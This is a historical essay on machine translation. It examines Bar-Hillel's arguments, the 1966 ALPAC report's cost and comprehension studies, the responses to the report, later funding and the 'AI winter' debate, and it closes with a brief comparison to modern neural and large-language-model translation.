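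In 1971 Lehmann and Stachowitz reassessed the goal for the US Air Force in *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. They drew on twenty consultants and recommended more funding, arguing that "quality translation can be achieved in the near future". Their centre in Texas was developing a translation system, so they had an interest in the answer. Garvin, who had written the rules for the 1954 program, thought that acceptable output was five to ten years away if funding was available. But neither he nor any other participant could define "acceptable", so the forecast is hard to judge.

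The study comes close to Bar-Hillel's position on the need for knowledge about the world. It gives the German sentence *Eisenhower folgte Truman*, which can mean that Eisenhower succeeded Truman or that he obeyed him. Only a system with information about the world would choose correctly, and Lehmann and Stachowitz judged such systems unattainable at the time.

Bar-Hillel took part in the study, and by then he conceded that he had used the term FAHQT in too absolute a sense and that the quality a translation needs depends on who will use it. He now wanted to give up full automation only "for the time being", and he recommended that research continue. He still thought the results were poor. Scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were using a descendant of one of the Georgetown programs, and Zarechnak, who ran the service, rated its output at about 80 per cent. Bar-Hillel rated it at 35 to 40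 and expected five more years of linguistic work to add about 15. Another participant pointed out that Zarechnak was judging how much information came through, while Bar-Hillel was judging how readable the English was.

Bar-Hillel's concession about users mattered more than the percentages. According to the study, scientists at Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation, could have a machine translation overnight or a human one within two weeks, and they always chose the machine translation. They evidently did not mind the extra reading time that he had considered intolerable.

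### Machines that learn

The largest gap in Bar-Hillel's 1960 proof that FAHQT was unattainable "altogether" is that it did not cover machines that learn, the one kind he thought might attain it. He wrote in the main survey that machines unable to learn would never consistently produce high-quality translations, but he said in the conclusion that he had left speculation about learning machines aside.

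Bar-Hillel returned to the question in *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation* (1962). He said a good translator needs both languages, general knowledge, expertise in the subject, and intelligence. He had once hoped that scientific prose might contain enough formal clues for a program to manage without the last three, but "it just didn't turn out this way". He also argued that a machine could not acquire what it lacked by training. The best-known learning program of the day played checkers, but its author had given it the rules and a set of strategies, and it learned only how to rank the strategies. He called talk of computers discovering grammar from large texts by "induction" irresponsible, and induction itself "nothing but a magic word". He concluded that translation by rigid rules was dead and that translation by learning was "still-born".

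Bar-Hillel knew the obvious objection that children learn a language from examples. He estimated that by the age of four or five, a child has heard and spoken no more than a few hundred thousand utterances. He thought this was far too little to build a grammar from nothing, so evolution must have prepared the child's brain for language, and computers have no such preparation. Even if this is true of children, it has little bearing on a machine that can read vastly more than a child hears.

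His earlier criticism of statistics, in section 1.5 of the survey, is easier to defend. He criticised groups that distrusted existing grammars and had people derive new rules from a body of text. He thought this wasteful, because the old grammars already rested on much more text than any project could analyse. He also objected to collecting word counts without a clear use for them. Both complaints were fair in 1960. A count of single words would always favour the more common sense of "pen", whatever the sentence. But he was judging small samples and hand-made rules, and did not foresee the results of machines doing the analysis themselves on a far larger scale.

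From the late 1980s, researchers at IBM used a computer to estimate translation probabilities from the English and French records of the Canadian parliament, with very little hand-written grammar. Neural networks replaced this approach in the 2010s, and today's strongest translation systems are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of general text as well as from translations. They combine learning with information about how words occur together, both of which Bar-Hillel had asked for in 1952. Nobody had to write the universal encyclopedia, because the models learned much of its contents, including the usual sizes of things, from existing text.

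Such models translate the sentence about the pen correctly. This alone is weak evidence, because the sentence appears in many discussions of machine translation and may have been in a model's training data. But the models can also handle new sentences of the same kind, so Bar-Hillel was wrong to say that no imaginable program could.

Whether machine translation systems meet Bar-Hillel's full definition depends on the languages and the text. For ordinary informative prose between widely written languages, the best systems match an average qualified translator or come close. They are less dependable in languages with little written material for training, and in long documents whose terms must stay consistent.

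Bar-Hillel's warning about smooth output applies more to language models than to anything built in 1960. The Air Force machine's clumsy English often alerted readers to possible errors. A language model's output is fluent even when the translation is wrong, so a reader who does not know the original language has no sign of the error. Where mistakes would have serious consequences, translation companies therefore still pay people to check the machine's work against the original, much like the partnership he recommended.

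## What did the 1966 ALPAC report find, and was it fair?

The government agencies that paid for machine translation research wanted to find out whether they would ever get usable translations for their money. The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had formed a joint group to coordinate their projects. In October 1963 the NSF's director, Leland Haworth, asked the National Academy of Sciences on their behalf for a committee of outside advisers. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), has 34 pages of text and about 90 of appendices.

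Nobody on the committee was still working on machine translation. Oettinger and David Hays of the RAND Corporation had worked on it, but according to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, both had become disillusioned. The other members who served until the end were a psychologist, a linguist and a computer scientist. The committee did hear evidence from active researchers, including Garvin and King.

The committee recognised two good reasons for an agency to fund such research: it might be worthwhile science, or it might soon save money or meet a practical need. It decided that the agencies had mostly funded it for practical reasons, so it began by asking how much translation the government needed.

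### The economic argument

The committee found no shortage of translators. About 500 had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government office that gave work to specialists who worked at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

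The committee also doubted that scientists needed as much translation as they were getting. In one sample, 76 per cent of physics papers were in English, and studies suggested that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less. When referees for American journals assessed translated Soviet articles, they would have accepted only 23 per cent of those on biophysics, but 76 per cent of those on cancer.

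The government was spending about $13 million a year on translation of all kinds. Over ten years it had spent about $20 million on research into machine translation "and closely related subjects". The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend so much to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry".

Hutchins thinks American spending on machine translation research was nearer $12–13 million. The committee's total includes $59,000 for the committee itself and more than $1.3 million for linguistic work at the University of Pennsylvania that was not directly about translation. It also includes $9.6 million from the Air Force, up to two-thirds of which he estimates may have gone into computer equipment. His correction is well supported, but it doesn't undermine the economic argument, because even $12 million was nearly a year's spending on translation.

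The committee's prices need some care, because some are for Russian words and others for English ones. In the main text, it compared $36 per 1,000 words for post-edited output from the Air Force's translating machine with $16 for JPRS, which makes the machine look more than twice as expensive. But the $36 is per 1,000 Russian words and the $16 per 1,000 English words, and a Russian text grows by about 35 per cent in English. An appendix makes the conversion:

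| Kind of translation | Cost per 1,000 Russian words |
|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 |
| Air Force machine, post-edited | $36 |
| Air Force outside contractors | $33 |
| JPRS | $21.60 |
| Air Force machine, unedited | $7.63 |

On this basis the post-edited machine output cost two-thirds more than JPRS translation. The true gap was wider, since the $36 left out overheads and the cost of the machine. Machine translation was also slow, taking 109 days for an average document, while JPRS promised 50 pages in 15 days. Most of the money went on post-editing and on assembling the final copy with its figures and equations. Typing the Russian into the machine accounted for only 11 per cent of the cost, so the print reader that people had wanted since 1954 would have saved little.

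### The argument about quality

The committee's first evidence was Georgetown's 1962 output, which the project had to post-edit. The edited version took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary human translation. Garvin, who had since moved to the Bunker-Ramo Corporation, told the committee that he would not advise his company to offer even a post-edited service.

The second piece of evidence was a reading test. Orr and Small (1967), in *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents*, gave technically trained readers the same Russian articles in human translation, in raw machine output and in post-edited output. The committee had their preliminary results for two subjects, which show how far readers fell short of those who had the human translation:

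| | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The committee did not explain how "comprehension level" differs from accuracy. By either measure the raw output was clearly worse, but readers still got most of the content from it. The earth sciences result is more damaging, because post-editing was expensive and hardly improved the comprehension level.

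John Carroll, the psychologist on the committee, ran the third test. In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) tested six English translations, three by people and three by machines, of 144 sentences from a Russian book on cybernetics. His raters were 18 Harvard science students who knew no Russian and 18 people who read it well. Each rater saw only one version of any sentence, out of context and in random order, and timed himself with a stopwatch. Raters first scored the English for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9. They then read the Russian original, or in the students' case a careful English version of it, and scored how much it added to what they had understood. A higher score on this second scale meant a less faithful translation.

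The students gave the human translations average scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for intelligibility, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that the general idea was clear "only after considerable study". The machine-translated sentences took about twice as long to read and rate. On average, the more intelligible translations were also more faithful.

Individual sentences did not always follow this pattern. The Russian for "by no means every machine may be called an automaton" appeared in the published human translation as "each machine is far from being called an automaton". The students rated this very clear, at 8.33, but its meaning is wrong. One machine translation, "by far not every machine is called automatic machine", scored 7.00 and is closer to the original.

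Carroll used isolated sentences because he thought each one should convey at least its core meaning by itself. This is a fair way to compare translations, but the committee used the result to judge how long a scientist needs for a whole paper in his own field. The method is poor for that purpose because the context of a paper would help him.

### When would unedited output have paid?

The committee wanted to know when raw machine output would be worth its low price. It calculated the saving *S* per 1,000 Russian words as

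*S* = *C*<sub>H</sub> − *C*<sub>M</sub> − *W* × *N* × (*T*<sub>M</sub> − *T*<sub>H</sub>)

Here *C*<sub>H</sub> and *C*<sub>M</sub> are the costs of the human and the machine translation, *W* is the cost of an hour of a reader's time, *N* is the number of readers, and *T*<sub>H</sub> and *T*<sub>M</sub> are the hours each reader needs for the human and the machine version. The committee used the JPRS price of $21.60 for human translation, $7.63 for machine translation and $10 for an hour of reading. Following Carroll, it assumed that the machine version took twice as long to read, 0.16 hours against 0.08. The saving is then $13.97 minus 80 cents per reader, so machine translation costs more overall once there are 18 readers. One agency distributed about 90 per cent of its translations in 175 copies, and the committee concluded that raw machine output would hardly ever save money.

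The doubled reading time is doubtful. Orr and Small's readers, who were given articles rather than isolated sentences, were only 21 per cent slower, though they also understood less, which the formula does not include. With their figure, the machine would break even at between 65 and 85 readers, depending on whether "21 per cent slower" describes speed or time. The committee also assumed that each copy had one reader who finished the document, although elsewhere it suspected that agencies were paying for translations nobody read. Its conclusion may still have been right for the documents with 175 copies, but the committee had no good evidence about the rest.

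In two other places the main text is harsher than its supporting appendices. The committee had 23 translators both translate and post-edit, and they averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. But the four fastest translators were about a third slower when post-editing, and the four slowest were more than a third faster. Eight found post-editing harder than translating and eight found it easier. In the main text, the committee reported only that post-editing took as long as translating and that people would do it for less pay. Just before that, it quoted at length from a magazine article by R. T. Beyer, a translator outside the experiment, who had found that editing took him at least as long as translating from scratch. Hutchins objects, with good reason, to this emphasis on the negative.

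The committee also called JPRS translations "superior" to the Air Force's. It based this on seven editors' rankings of five texts from each source. The texts were on different subjects, and one of the Air Force's five was an unedited human draft, which came last. Carroll's statistics in the appendix show that the difference could easily have been chance.

### How the committee used the 1954 sentences

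The committee printed parts of a Russian article on space biology as translated by four systems of the time. The Air Force machine translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words have both meanings. A system at Euratom, which was essentially Georgetown's, called guinea pigs "the maritime piglets" in a list of experimental animals.

Below these samples, the report printed eleven sentences from the 1954 demonstration, all from the chemistry group, such as "TNT is produced from coal." The committee pointed out that the older sentences were more readable. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging" and the later translations of general scientific text "uniformly discouraging".

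Hutchins, who counts twelve sentences, says this comparison was perhaps "a major flaw" in the committee's method. The four systems were meant for general use, two of them were still prototypes, and nobody had prepared them for the article. The 1954 program could handle only the kind of sentences Garvin had built it for.

This objection is not decisive, because the committee did not treat the demonstration as a standard that later systems should have reached. It described the 1954 text as "simple, or selected", and added in a footnote that excellent output from such text was "of no practical and limited theoretical significance". It was warning readers against judging the field by a showcase, which is also Hutchins's concern.

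The presentation was still misleading. "Selected" was too weak a word, because Garvin had fitted the dictionary codes to the sentences. A reader who did not know this could easily conclude that the field had gone backwards in ten years. The committee did not mention that two of the systems were prototypes, and it did not distinguish between the kinds of error the systems made. Words such as KOSMONAVTOV, which two of the systems left in Russian, needed only a dictionary entry. "Cages of different fabrics" resulted from a much harder problem that Bar-Hillel had written about, how to choose between a word's meanings.

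### What the committee recommended

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee thought a sudden success in machine translation very unlikely, but it did not recommend ending all research. It wrote that it was wise to "press forward undaunted, in the name of science", as long as nobody expected better practical translation soon.

The ALPAC report recommended that the government fund two things. The first was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, including "experiments in translation, with machine aids or without". Government agencies should support this work as a science and not judge it by its usefulness to translators. The second was better translation by people, including ways to measure quality, fewer delays, and machine aids.

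The committee had seen two such aids in Europe. At Mannheim, the West German armed forces' translation agency used a computer to print a glossary of each document's technical terms. In a small trial, translators without the glossary took 66 per cent more time on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors. At Luxembourg, the European Coal and Steel Community's computer searched a store of earlier sentences for those closest to the one the translator was working on. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* points out that translation memories in today's software work this way, so the committee chose well here.

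Before publication, a second Academy committee feared that the report, read alone, might end support for computational linguistics as well as machine translation. At its request, Pierce estimated that computational linguistics needed $600,000 to $700,000 a year at each of four or five centres, or $2.5–3 million a year in all. This was more than the government had been spending on machine translation, which averaged $2 million a year. He argued for large projects because "miniature models of language", a description that fits the 1954 program, "have proved seriously deceptive in the past".

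### Replies

Some researchers agreed with the committee about the state of machine translation at the time. Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, told Pierce that machine translation served no useful purpose without post-editing and was probably uneconomical with it. But he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be possible.

Georgetown's researchers were angry. R. Ross Macdonald, who then directed their project (not the Macdonald who described the demonstration in 1954), complained that the committee had not discussed the subject with them. He thought it should have looked more closely at places that used machine translation, such as Euratom and Oak Ridge. He admitted that exaggerated claims had turned many people against the field, but predicted that machine translation would be freely usable within four to five years.

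His complaint about users was strong. The committee knew of only two attempts to give readers unedited output and wrote that both had failed. By early 1967, however, 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge had used such output regularly for two years. An official there said it cost no less than human translation but came much faster. Ten years later the laboratory was still running a rewritten version of the Georgetown system, which Jordan (1977) called inexpensive, fast and "highly useful". Twenty regular users would not have justified $20 million, but they show that the committee was wrong to treat the need for post-editing as settled.

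In the Soviet Union, Kulagina, Mel'chuk and Rozentsveyg replied that the committee had confused a scientific problem with a practical one. Lehmann and Stachowitz quote their view that poor practical results called for more research. The three also expected a high-quality system within about five years if a well-equipped centre took on the work. Lehmann and Stachowitz questioned the committee's sense of scale, noting that IBM had spent far more on developing one programming language, PL/I, than anyone had spent on machine translation since it began.

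Hutchins accepts that the machine output was poor and did not justify the spending, and that translators needed better tools. His main criticism is that the committee considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian, ignoring business and all other language pairs. Since the committee was answering its sponsors' question, this limits where its conclusions apply more than it undermines its reasoning. Many people applied the conclusions more widely anyway, and Hutchins says that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful".

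### Funding after 1966

Part of the decline came before the report. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. The Air Force's annual spending on research fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, then rose to $2 million in 1964 and dropped to $680,000 the next year.

The cuts after 1966 are harder to quantify. Lehmann and Stachowitz wrote in 1971 that few groups had received any support in the previous five years, and that most of these could only update old systems. Hutchins says the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. But the money did not stop at once, and Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975.

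The Air Force also kept paying for systems it could use. Peter Toma, who had left Georgetown's project in 1962, later developed a Russian–English system called SYSTRAN. *Optimization of Russian-English Machine Translation System* (1972), by Toma and two colleagues, describes a year's work to improve it under an Air Force contract. The European Commission acquired a version of SYSTRAN in 1976, and a year later a program from the University of Montreal began translating Canadian weather forecasts from English into French. Canada and the European institutions both had to publish in more than one language, a need the committee had not considered.

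### Was it an "AI winter"?

Later writers often say that the report began the first "AI winter" in research funding. *A Lost Croatian Cybernetic Machine Translation Program* (2019) calls it the catalyst. *A brief history of AI* (2021) blames funding cuts in the late 1960s on both the ALPAC report and the Lighthill report, a critical review of AI for a British research council. But the Lighthill report appeared in 1973, too late to have caused those cuts.

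The historian Thomas Haigh rejects the idea of a first AI winter in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. He agrees that American funding for machine translation dried up after 1966. But people usually date the supposed AI winter from 1974 to 1980, and generally remember the mid-1960s as a golden age. The main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership figures don't measure funding, and Haigh allows that the few leading laboratories may have suffered in the 1970s. He connects this partly with a 1973 law that limited the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, to work with a direct military use.

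The committee's accounts support Haigh's separation of machine translation from AI. ARPA paid for most AI research in the 1960s, but it is not among the agencies listed as funding machine translation. "Winter" is a reasonable name for what happened to machine translation in the United States. Haigh places the real winter for AI as a whole after the late 1980s, when the boom in expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules, collapsed. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, he describes that winter as a two-decade slump.
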